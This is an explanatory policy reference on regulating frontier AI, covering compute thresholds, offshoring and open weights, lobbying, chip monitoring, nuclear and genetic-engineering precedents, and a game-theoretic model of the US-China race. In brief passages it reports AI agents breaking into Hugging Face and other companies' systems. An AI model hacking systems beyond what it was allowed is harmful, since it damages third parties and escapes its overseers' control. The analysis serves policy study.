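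Crowell & Moring describe two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would let victims sue over hacking by AI agents. A victim such as Hugging Face could then recover its losses whether or not the developer had released the model. The damages might be small for a developer with billions in revenue, but a lawsuit would also force it to hand over internal records.

### Compute thresholds age

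Lawmakers define frontier models by training compute because officials can estimate it before a model exists. But engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so a model can fall outside the definition and still be as capable as those it covers.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a wide uncertainty range of about five to fourteen months. Halving every eight months is close to a threefold gain each year. Ball gives a faster rate of around 400% a year, or fivefold if taken literally. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, an ability that needs *C* operations today needs *C*/*g*^*t* after *t* years.

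| Years from now | Threefold gain each year | Fivefold gain each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^23 |

If the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year, matching a model trained today with 10^26 operations would take about a ninth as much computing in two years. That is far below the American threshold and just above the European one, which is a tenth of the American. A company that trains its model on a stronger model's answers may need even less.

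Developers keep spending more, so models trained with more than 10^26 operations become common. Ball objects that a fixed threshold will eventually cover smaller firms that can't afford to comply. Changing the threshold can't both spare these firms and cover models that reach older abilities with less compute. Raising it keeps the law focused on the newest models but exempts the ones that need less compute, while lowering it covers those but also many harmless models.

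The right compute threshold depends on the law's purpose. If the law is meant to discover new dangers early, the threshold can rise as frontier models use more compute, because the companies with the most computing power also benefit from better algorithms and will usually reach a new ability first. Society then has a year or two to repair its software or improve its defences before other developers catch up. If the law is meant to keep a known ability out of circulation permanently, a compute threshold will fail within a few years.

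Other proposals use different definitions. A bill text from the Office of Senator Warner (2026) covers any model that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten national security or public safety. This definition has no compute figure to become outdated, but nobody can apply it with confidence until the model has been built and tested, so it would be a poor trigger for a training licence. Anthropic's framework keeps a size threshold and also requires the company to have over $500 million a year in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. The spending test would cover a well-funded start-up with no sales, which the state laws largely miss.

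### Moving abroad and publishing the weights

A developer that dislikes a country's rules might take its work elsewhere. How easily it can do so depends on which part of the work it needs to move.

If a company moved abroad to escape a law, its data centres would be the hardest thing to relocate, because replacements usually take years to build. Chips are easy to ship, but the United States requires licences to export the best ones to many countries, which gives it some control over where the company could set up.

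Rented computing is much more mobile. A developer's engineers can remotely start a training run on machines in another country. Chinese developers have already rented restricted chips in overseas data centres to get around American export rules. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on this loophole on 16 November 2026, and that Nvidia will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. Governments and suppliers therefore have ways to respond, but it's too early to know how well these measures work.

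Staff can move too, though more slowly. A few hundred key researchers would have to move home, get new visas and possibly live under a worse legal system, and a competitor that stayed could hire those who refused. Moving from California to Texas is far easier than moving from the United States to the Gulf, so relocation threatens a state law more than a federal one.

Moving abroad also lets a developer avoid only some rules. A licensing requirement for training applies where the training happens, unless Congress extends it to American companies' work abroad, but a rule on sales applies wherever the model is sold. A developer that trained its model in Abu Dhabi would still have to meet the AI Act's requirements to sell it in Paris, and few companies would give up the American or European market to avoid publishing a safety framework. The threat to leave may still influence legislators who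 can't tell whether a company means it.

Publishing a model's weights puts it further beyond the law's reach, because no order can recall them. Anyone can then remove the safeguards with little computing and run the model on their own machines. Khan notes that incident reporting fails in this case, because the developer can't observe accidents there.

Most leading American developers have a strong commercial reason not to release their models' weights, since they earn money by selling access to them. The gap in the law is wider for companies that profit in other ways, such as by selling chips or advertising, and for foreign developers with no American business to lose. Ball thinks the benefits of open-weight frontier models probably outweigh the added risks for now, though he expects this could change.

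### Lobbying, elections and economic dependence

Companies can also try to block a law or weaken it before it passes. Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, on all issues including AI. Leading the Future, a political committee whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million that year to support candidates who favour light, national rules. Anthropic, by contrast, announced in February 2026 that it would give $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. These figures date from early in the election cycle, so they don't show what each side had spent by the November election.

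The industry is therefore divided, but on these figures the opponents of stricter rules started with about six times as much money. Judging by the results, it didn't win them the election. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won his race, and Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. People vote for many reasons, though, and campaign money may matter more in a primary that few people follow than in a national election.

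Lobbying probably has its greatest effect on details that voters never see. In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers after months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Developers also write much of the first draft of their own regulation. OpenAI's framework asks Congress to override state laws on frontier safety. Khan warns that if Congress does this before CAISI has working test methods, developers will for a time face neither the state rules nor an effective federal replacement. Definitions can also take years to settle. Khan notes that four years after Congress ordered operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks, officials still hadn't decided which attacks count.

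Governments have their own reasons to regulate the industry lightly. The four largest spenders plan to spend the equivalent of more than 2% of American economic output in 2026, though some of the money goes abroad. A legislator who votes to slow that spending risks blame for lost construction jobs and falling pensions. When Huang resigned in November, Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value within days. President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the board to take him back, and it did.

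This dependence makes governments selective about which companies they constrain, more than it makes them powerless. The administration that helped Huang had been willing to act against Anthropic in June. Clear standards and a right of appeal, both missing in that case, would also make the rules harder to weaken quietly.

### Few companies, large sites and scarce chips

Frontier AI is easier to find than most software, for the reasons Curl and Rozenshtein give. Ball, who is sceptical of a central regulator, accepts that governments can observe frontier development fairly well without a huge increase in staff, because so few firms do it.

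A training run of 10^26 operations needs about 32,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, running for three months. Each H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second, and software usually achieves perhaps 40% of that, which gives about 3 × 10^21 operations in 90 days. With cooling, the chips would draw around 45 megawatts, about as much as 35,000 American homes. Newer chips would reduce the number required, but a developer would still need thousands of them.

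Officials can check on a developer without understanding its model by comparing chip sales, electricity use and cloud contracts with what the developer has declared. Chip makers and cloud providers can refuse unlicensed customers. Because there are so few suppliers, a government that works with Taiwan, the Netherlands and the main chip designers can influence training far beyond its borders.

Better algorithms weaken control over computing over time. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, an ability that takes 32,000 chips today would take about 3,600 in two years. Those chips would draw some 5 megawatts, which an ordinary commercial data centre could supply without attracting attention. Control over computing is therefore most useful for the newest models and for the first year or two after an ability appears.

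Counting chips is also better suited to monitoring the training of models than their use. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from models that OpenAI had already trained, and running them took a small fraction of the computing needed to train them. An inspector who counted chips would have seen nothing unusual. To prevent a similar accident, the inspector would need access to the company's test procedures and logs of its agents' actions.

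## How did governments control private work in nuclear energy and genetic engineering?

The US government has dealt with privately funded research on dangerous technology before. In nuclear energy, a 1946 statute bound every laboratory in the country, whoever paid for its work. In genetic engineering, the federal rules of 1976 were a condition of research grants, and private companies followed them mostly by choice. Neither case matches AI exactly, because the public sector paid for most of the early research in both.

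### The state as sole supplier

The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, left the US government with the only American plants that could make large amounts of *fissile material*, the enriched uranium or plutonium that bombs and most power reactors need. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* turned that position into a legal monopoly. It made a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the owner of all fissile material in the country, including any that a private laboratory produced with its own money. The laboratory would receive compensation and might get permission to keep possession of the material.

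The act did not require a licence for research, and two of its sections exempt research explicitly. A company could study reactors at its own expense, but it usually had to get fissile material for experiments from the commission, which could supply only amounts too small for a bomb. The commission had to take the material back from anyone who ignored its safety standards, and it could inspect private nuclear research and demand reports.

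Congress also anticipated ways around the monopoly. The act made it a crime to take part, even indirectly, in producing fissile material abroad. Anyone who moved more than trivial quantities of mined uranium ore needed a licence. Inventors could not patent a process useful only for making fissile material or weapons, and they had to report such inventions to the commission.

The secrecy rules covered weapons, the production of fissile material and its use to generate power. Information on these subjects was *restricted data* from the moment anyone discovered it, unless the commission decided it was safe to publish. Anyone who passed it on with intent to injure the United States could be sentenced to death.

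Controlling nuclear material seems to have worked better than controlling information. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 with the help of spies, and nine countries now have nuclear weapons. Mark and Scher point out that no terrorist group is known to have one and suggest that the secrecy rules may deserve some of the credit. The difficulty of getting fissile material is a better explanation, since much of the physics has been public for decades, as the *Progressive* case showed.

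In 1940, six years before the Atomic Energy Act and without any law requiring it, physicists in the United States began withholding papers that might help Germany build a bomb. One paper contained a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong, turned to heavy water instead and never obtained enough of it. Secrecy helped because few people knew the result and all of them wanted to keep it from Germany.

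Control of nuclear material had gaps too, especially once private companies began handling it. In 1965, the AEC found that a fuel company in Apollo, Pennsylvania, could not account for roughly 90 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for several bombs. Investigators never established where all of it went, but they knew it was missing because the government had recorded how much it supplied.

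### Licences for private reactors

Congress replaced the monopoly with a licensing system in 1954. The official history *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) attributes the change mainly to fear of falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union in civilian nuclear power. One commissioner warned in 1953 of a "nuclear power race" that would draw energy-poor countries towards Moscow. Fear of a rival had also helped to justify the monopoly in 1946. The new act let private companies own reactors and, for the first time, required the AEC to protect the public from the hazards of commercial nuclear power.

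A company that wanted to build a reactor first applied for a construction permit. It submitted a safety analysis, which the AEC's staff and a panel of outside experts each reviewed before the commissioners decided. The company could start building with some questions still open, as long as there was "reasonable assurance" that the plant would be safe. Once the plant was finished, the company needed a second licence to load fuel and run it, and had to show that the plant met all the requirements. Until a 1964 law allowed private ownership, the government owned the fuel and lent it to operators, so a company could not have fuelled an unlicensed reactor.

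This system's weakness was that the regulator also had the job of getting reactors built. In January 1956, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build an advanced type of reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The outside experts reported that there wasn't enough information to be sure it could run there safely. Before the commission ruled, its chairman told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The commissioners approved the permit in August by three votes to one, and refused to give Michigan's governor the experts' report. One commissioner who voted for it explained that waiting for proof of safety might delay "a very important program".

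Congress responded in 1957 by requiring public hearings and making the experts' reports public. The reactor near Detroit later opened, and it partly melted down in 1966 without injuring anyone. In 1974, Congress split the AEC and gave its regulatory work to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

AI regulators could face similar conflicts. The Commerce Department houses the government's AI testers and also promotes American exports. If developers needed one approval to train a model and another to use it, whoever decided on the second would be under pressure to grant it, because the developer would already have spent its money.

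### What control cost the nuclear industry

The government's monopoly kept private companies out of commercial nuclear power for eight years. Executives told Congress in 1953 that they could not make progress without access to restricted information. After 1954, the cost of building reactors and the risk of an accident held companies back more than regulation did, according to Walker and Wellock. The Atomic Energy Commission did research for them and waived its fuel charges for seven years, but many utilities still hesitated.

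Insurance was the biggest obstacle. Private insurers offered up to $60 million of cover for each reactor, more than any other industry could get, but not enough for a serious accident near a city. General Electric threatened to stop work on a plant it was building unless the government helped. In 1957, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover. So in this period the industry mainly asked for more government involvement. By 1962, six sizeable power reactors had started operating, two of them without subsidies.

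Licensing became a heavier burden later. The NRC counts 126 operating licences over about five decades, and about 100 other plants that began the licensing process but didn't complete it. Regulation can't explain all of those failures, since demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities expected after 1973 and high interest rates made long projects expensive. But the two-stage system could ruin an owner that had already built its plant. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost more than $5 billion and never operated commercially, largely because state and local officials refused to take part in evacuation planning.

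In 1989, the NRC introduced a combined licence to build and operate a reactor. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes it as a way to make the process more efficient and predictable. Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia received combined licences in 2012 but opened about seven years late, in 2023 and 2024, at more than twice their original estimated cost. Most of the problems came from construction, so a faster licence alone would not have made nuclear power cheap.

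### Genetic engineering and the Asilomar meeting

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called *recombinant DNA*. Some worried they might create a new disease by accident. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they did.

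In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to resume most genetic engineering research under safeguards that became stricter as the possible danger rose. They also agreed to keep postponing a few kinds of experiment. They could agree to this partly because nearly everyone doing the research worked in a university or public institute, where researchers who waited lost some time and perhaps some credit but did not risk losing a market.

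The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued guidelines in June 1976 based on the Asilomar agreement. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory containment, from ordinary good practice to sealed rooms like those used for the deadliest viruses. They also prohibited some experiments and most cultures larger than 10 litres. A laboratory that broke the rules could lose its grant. In 1978, NIH extended the guidelines to all recombinant DNA work at any institution that received its money for such research, including projects funded by others.

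Private companies that took no NIH money were free to ignore its rules. In 1977, a federal committee concluded that existing laws could not cover all recombinant DNA research and recommended a new one. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a national commission to license the work, while Representative Paul Rogers wanted the health department to regulate it. They also disagreed about whether federal rules should override stricter local ones, much as members of Congress do now over AI.

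None of the bills passed. Many scientists who had supported the guidelines lobbied against turning them into law. New evidence also made the danger look smaller. For example, experiments suggested that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* could hardly survive in people, let alone cause an epidemic. Congress had a fairly good reason to lose interest, and no known epidemic has come from ordinary gene-splicing since.

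Britain solved the legal problem more simply, by using its workplace safety law in 1978 to require anyone planning genetic engineering, whether at a university or a company, to notify the authorities. The American gap therefore resulted from the laws Congress had passed, not from anything special about private research.

### A city that covered private laboratories

Harvard University's plan for a high-containment laboratory alarmed its neighbours in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In July 1976, the city council asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to suspend riskier recombinant DNA work for three months, and later extended the pause. The council appointed a review board of local residents, none of whom did this kind of research. The board heard from scientists on both sides for months, then recommended letting the work proceed under the NIH guidelines with some extra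 precautions.

The Cambridge city council made this an ordinance in February 1977. It applied to every laboratory in the city regardless of funding, whereas Congress could not pass a national law that did the same. In 1981, as companies began to arrive, the city amended the ordinance to require permits and cover large-scale production.

Biotechnology companies came to Cambridge despite its rules. Biogen, one of the first in the industry, opened there soon after the ordinance passed, and the city now has one of the largest concentrations of biotechnology companies in the world. The main attraction was surely being close to Harvard and MIT. The ordinance may have helped a little, because companies could find out in advance what the city would require, while other towns might object after a company had built its laboratory.

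### Why companies followed rules that did not bind them

Most American companies said they would follow the NIH guidelines, and in 1980 NIH set up a formal scheme for them. A company could register its safety committee and submit its plans for review, and NIH would protect its trade secrets. Several asked to exceed the 10-litre limit because they could not manufacture anything within it. NIH could not fine a company that did not take part.

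Companies had several reasons to cooperate. An accident or open defiance might have revived the bills in Congress. Companies also expected to need approval from the Food and Drug Administration to sell their drugs, and wanted a good safety record when they applied. NIH repeatedly relaxed the guidelines as the evidence improved, which made compliance easier. By the early 1980s, most experiments needed little more than ordinary precautions.

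Before that, strict rules for grant holders could leave them at a disadvantage. In 1978, a Harvard team racing to copy the human insulin gene had to work in a British military laboratory at Porton Down, because the guidelines required the highest level of containment for human DNA. The experiment failed. The same month, Genentech, a private company, and its academic partners announced that they had produced human insulin in bacteria. They succeeded mostly because they built the gene chemically instead of taking it from human cells. The guidelines treated synthetic DNA more leniently, whoever used it.

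The US government eventually regulated genetic engineering companies through their products, regardless of who had funded the research. In 1986, the White House divided responsibility for genetically engineered products among the agencies that already regulated drugs, crops and pesticides. That year, the Environmental Protection Agency fined a California company, Advanced Genetic Sciences, for injecting modified bacteria into trees outdoors without a permit.

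This history somewhat supports voluntary rules for AI, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Biologists were learning that their work was safer than they had feared, and the rules were becoming cheaper to follow. Frontier AI developers are building more capable systems each year, and some of those systems have already broken into other companies' computers. If safeguards become more expensive and competition intensifies, voluntary compliance is likely to weaken.

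### Limits on money for stem cell research

Embryonic stem cell research is the clearest example of private work continuing when a government restricts only its own funding. These cells can turn into any type of tissue, but obtaining them usually destroys an embryo. Since 1996, Congress has barred the health department from funding research that destroys embryos. In 1998, James Thomson at the University of Wisconsin became the first to isolate human embryonic stem cells, using money from the biotechnology company Geron and a laboratory separate from his federally funded one.

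President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for embryonic stem cell research in 2001, but only for cell lines that already existed. Creating new lines with private money remained legal. Some universities bought duplicate equipment to avoid using federally funded equipment on ineligible lines. California voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research in 2004. President Obama lifted most of the restrictions in 2009, but Congress kept its ban on funding the destruction of embryos.

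The funding limits probably slowed the research by making it awkward and discouraging young scientists who relied on federal grants. They did not stop it or give the government any say over how private laboratories did the work. To prohibit the research, a legislature had to ban it directly, as South Dakota did in 2000 when it outlawed research that destroys embryos, regardless of who funded it. A funding limit would constrain frontier AI developers even less.

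### The 2025 order on dangerous biological research

President Trump returned to the problem of private funding on 5 May 2025 with an executive order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). It suspended federal funding for dangerous *gain-of-function* research, meaning experiments that could do serious harm by making a pathogen deadlier, easier to spread or harder to treat. An earlier policy on such research was due to take effect the next day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order required officials to revise or replace that policy within 120 days.

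It also gave them 180 days, until the start of November 2025, to develop a strategy to "govern, limit, and track" dangerous research that receives no federal funding. If they lacked the legal authority to do this, they had to draft a law for the president to consider.

The replacement policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. In a footnote, the government concedes that stopping all such research in the United States requires further legislation. Under the policy, a group of officials will explore options for privately funded work, though the strategy for that work was due eight months earlier. The government does not appear to have published either the strategy or a draft law.

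The new policy does use federal funding to reach further than most earlier rules did. Any institution that takes federal money for life sciences must look for dangerous research in all its laboratories, including in privately funded projects, and report what it finds each year. An institution that breaks the policy can lose its current grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years. A false statement can also lead to prosecution or a fraud claim.

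The policy is less clear about whether a funded institution must stop a dangerous project that someone else pays for. It "strongly encourages" procedures for stopping such projects. The 2025 order also directs agencies to make grant recipients certify that they don't take part in dangerous research that breaks its rules, which could amount to a ban. Private companies with no federal funding are only encouraged to comply and warned that refusing may hurt their chances of getting federal grants and contracts later.

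The NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to researchers dated 28 July, says that the NIH is working with other departments on implementation. The agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance, and the suspension of federal funding continues until they do.

The US government also tries to control access to synthetic DNA, which someone could use to rebuild a dangerous virus. Laboratories buy much of it from specialist suppliers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the White House issued new screening rules on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. From October 2027, federally funded researchers will have to buy from certified suppliers that check their customers and screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA. Machines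 that print DNA inside a laboratory may run only jobs that an approved screening program has cleared.

Suppliers that want federally funded customers may screen everyone, which would extend the rule well beyond grant holders. But a supplier that serves only private customers can skip the expense and charge less. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to combine two bills that would cover all suppliers, and says that major American DNA companies have endorsed such a law. Responsible companies have a commercial reason to want one, since it would stop competitors from undercutting them by skipping screening.

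Congress has regulated some private biological research by controlling the materials it uses. Under a 2002 law, any laboratory that possesses certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, including anthrax and Ebola, must register with the government and accept inspections, even if it is privately funded. People with access need clearance from the FBI. Some experiments, such as making a listed pathogen resistant to a drug that doctors use against it, require federal approval first. The law's main weakness is that it covers only listed pathogens and toxins, and a scientist might make a harmless-looking microbe dangerous before officials think of adding it.

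### How closely AI resembles either case

| | Nuclear energy, 1946 to early 1960s | Genetic engineering, 1975 to early 1980s | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce material | Fissile material, initially from government plants | None for most experiments | Advanced chips, from a few private suppliers |
| Number of sites | 14 power reactors running or under construction by 1962 | Hundreds of laboratories | About five frontier developers using very large data centres |
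| Speed | Years to build a reactor | Weeks or months for an experiment | Months to train a model, seconds to copy it |
| Private money | Very little before 1954, then a growing share | Little at first; Genentech's 1980 share sale raised about $35 million | Almost all |
| Who led the research | Government laboratories | Universities with public grants | Private companies |

Mark and Scher compare chips to fissile material and better algorithms to nuclear science. The comparison works for the largest training runs, because governments can trace the chips those runs need. But the Atomic Energy Commission owned the material it controlled, while a regulator today would have to control chips that private companies make by the million and also sell for harmless uses.

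Physics also sets a rough minimum for how much fissile material a bomb needs, which better designs can lower only so far, while the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability keeps falling. Every new bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium, but a trained model can be copied any number of times. Chip controls could therefore help a government decide who trains the next frontier model, but they would be a poor way to contain a model whose weights had leaked.

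Once somebody has published a model's weights, AI looks more like genetic engineering, where many small laboratories can use cheap and widely available tools. The American experience suggests that governments then have to regulate suppliers or finished products. For AI, the suppliers might be cloud companies, which could check large customers as DNA suppliers do. Product rules would cover what businesses build with the model, but not a criminal who runs it at home.

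Licensing can in principle be fast enough for AI. The AEC approved the reactor near Detroit in about seven months by postponing the hardest safety questions. Developers can release several models in that time, so an AI regulator would do better to start its review during training. That requires inspectors who can understand the work as it happens.

The AEC had experts because its own laboratories had invented much of the nuclear technology, and NIH could consult the biologists it funded. A new American AI regulator would have to hire most of its experts from the companies it oversees.

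Private funding did not legally prevent governments from controlling work in either field. The 1946 act, the Cambridge ordinance and the 2002 law on pathogens all applied to private laboratories. Koonin's broad doubt that governments can constrain such work therefore looks too strong, at least for work inside their own borders. Political obstacles are harder to overcome than legal ones. Congress took control of nuclear energy before a commercial industry existed to object, but it failed to pass a law on genetic engineering even though the companies were tiny.

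Drug regulation is a better precedent for imposing controls on a large existing private industry. In 1962, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs worked before selling them, and gave the Food and Drug Administration more control over tests on people. Manufacturers had resisted the bill for years, but it passed within months of the news that thalidomide, a sedative sold widely in Europe, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies.

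## How does the argument that regulation hands the lead to China work?

The rival argument, in its usual American form, has four premises:

1. A lead in AI brings lasting military or economic power.
2. Regulation slows the country that adopts it.
3. The rival, usually China, will not slow down too.
4. Losing the lead would do more harm than the regulation prevents.

The conclusion that a country shouldn't regulate depends on all four premises. If rivals will catch up within months regardless, the country has little to lose by regulating. A rule that adds two days of paperwork for a developer can't make a country lose its lead. And someone who accepts the first three premises can still support a rule that prevents a bad enough disaster.

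In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, divides it into three assumptions: that a lead lasts, that rules slow developers enough to matter, and that arriving first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away. He says its supporters claim that every extra month of speed is worth more than any reduction in risk, but few of them would go that far. A moderate supporter could object to one burdensome rule and accept several lighter ones, so refuting the extreme claim leaves much of the argument unanswered.

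### Who makes the argument

Technology companies used this argument before anyone proposed regulating frontier models. Abiri cites notes that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, brought to a 2018 Senate hearing, which included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. At a 2023 Senate hearing, a technology trade group said that excessive regulation would give an advantage to "authoritarian nations". Dario Amodei of Anthropic told Congress the same year that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries.

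President Trump made the argument official policy in January 2025, when he revoked President Biden's order on AI and called its requirements a threat to American technological leadership. Days later, R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, caused alarm in Washington. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, wrote that Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", and added "Obviously not".

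In March 2025, companies sent the White House suggestions for an AI plan. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and said that state AI laws could undermine national security. Google asked for a federal law to override state laws on frontier models. The Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, had made the economic half of the case in 2021, arguing that the EU's AI Act would add overhead to all spending on AI.

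Many people who want the United States to lead also want regulation. In his farewell address, Biden said that America must lead the world in AI and that AI needed safeguards. Senator Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China" at a Senate hearing in May 2025, and later put out a framework for frontier AI.

Trump used the argument on 21 May 2026 when he called off the signing of the first version of his executive order on testing models. He said that the United States was ahead of China and everyone else, and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*). According to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026), which cites the New York Times, the draft would have let developers volunteer their models for government review 14 to 90 days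 before release. Trump feared that oversight could become a "blocker". The version he signed in June reduced the maximum to 30 days.

Trump's worry about the draft had some basis. Companies could decline the voluntary review, which should have kept it from slowing them much, but Jeffrey Kessler's later testimony to Congress suggested that refusing such requests could be risky. Still, the government's request delayed GPT-5.6 by less than two weeks, which is short compared with a lead of several months.

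By September, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman were asking for slower development. ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that Trump said he did not want to cede the advantage to China. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump and his allies dismissed the companies' concerns as overblown or self-serving. But the executives wanted a coordinated slowdown, so they may still have accepted that slowing down alone would help competitors.

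### Anthropic's case for both a lead and regulation

A week before the cancelled signing, Anthropic published its own version of the argument in *2028* (2026). The company agrees that a lead over China matters a great deal and that the Chinese government wants to take it. But it concludes that the United States should slow China down, and it does not object to safety rules at home. It wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, an end to Chinese developers' use of restricted chips in overseas data centres, and action against distillation. It thinks democracies could use these measures to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

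Anthropic expects a close race to make safety harder. Companies would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A large lead would ease both pressures. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar case in 2024, writing that the United States could "cash in" part of a "healthy lead" to spend more time on safety.

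This version is more consistent than the usual one, because a country can protect its lead by slowing its rival as well as by speeding up. But a company that has time for safety may not use it, especially when its nearest competitor is another American company. Making sure it does would take a law or an agreement among the companies. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in these policies, since they would weaken Chinese developers that sell cheaper models and, by Anthropic's account, copy its models.

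### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a simple mathematical model of this kind of competition. Several teams race to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a team that adds safety slows down by the same amount.

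The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by an amount *L*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can win only by setting its own safety just below *s* − *L*. It compares two options:

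- Overtaking is worth almost *s* − *L*, the probability that its own AI will work.
- Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader's AI works with probability *s* and the rival values that success at 1 − *e*.

Overtaking is better when *s* − *L* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *L*/*e*. The leader can therefore afford to be as safe as *L*/*e* but no safer. Since safety can't exceed 1, its level is:

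*s* = the smaller of 1 and *L*/*e*

Armstrong and colleagues give the same rule. With a lead of 0.2 and *e* = 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. The rival would then get 0.2 whether it overtook or stayed behind, so it has no reason to overtake.

Doubling the lead to 0.4 would raise safety to 0.8, which is the effect Anthropic hopes for. Halving *e* to 0.25 would raise safety just as much. Governments might lower *e* by building trust or sharing the benefits of AI, and might raise it by describing the contest as a fight for survival.

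The model doesn't include laws, but its rules can be used to work out what would happen if a government set a minimum safety level for the leader alone. The figures in the table are this reference's own calculations, using the same lead of 0.2 and *e* of 0.5.

| Legal minimum for the leader | Winner | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leader | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.3 | Leader | 0.4 | 60% |
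| 0.5 | Rival | Just under 0.3 | Just over 70% |
| 0.6 | Rival | Just under 0.4 | Just over 60% |
| 0.9 | Rival | Just under 0.7 | Just over 30% |

A minimum of 0.3 changes nothing, because the leader is already more careful than that. At 0.5, the rival cuts its safety to just under 0.3 and wins, and a disaster becomes more likely, as opponents of regulation fear. At 0.9, the rival still wins, but it can do so while being fairly careful, so the chance of disaster falls by almost half. The leader would still prefer no law. It values the rival's success at half its own, so this outcome is worth about 0.35 to it, compared with 0.4 in the unregulated race.

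The result changes if there is a second American company 0.05 behind the leader, with the Chinese team still 0.2 behind. Without a law, the leader's safety drops to 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, because its closest competitor is now much nearer. A legal minimum of 0.4 for both American companies would raise the leader's safety to 0.4, and the Chinese team would still have no reason to overtake. This calculation is also this reference's own. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete closely with one another, so a race with several American teams is probably more realistic than one with a single team per country. If so, domestic law could remove some of the pressure to reduce safety without giving up the country's lead.

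Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know more about each other. If two teams' capabilities are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.5, and *e* is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50% when neither team knows its own or its rival's capability. It rises to 67% when both teams know both capabilities, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts back on safety. But secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to trust each other, so hiding results isn't an easy solution.

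The model can't establish whether the rival argument is true, because it assumes the argument's first three premises: one winner takes everything, safety work always slows development, and nobody restrains the rival. But several companies can sell good AI models at once, and some safety work makes a product better. Nobody can measure *L* or *e*, so a legislator can't use the model to find the level at which a rule becomes too strict. The model does show that a rule can be harmless at one level and lose the lead at another, so the strength of a rule matters as much as whether one exists.

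### What a lead is worth

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls the strongest form of the first premise the dominance doctrine. Its supporters expect AI systems to take over most of the work of AI research. Progress would then depend on how good a country's AI already is, so the leader would improve fastest and the gap would keep growing. The leader could use its AI to design new weapons, disable an opponent's computers or build a much better missile defence. Eventually it could disarm its rivals with little loss to itself, a position supporters call a *decisive strategic advantage*.

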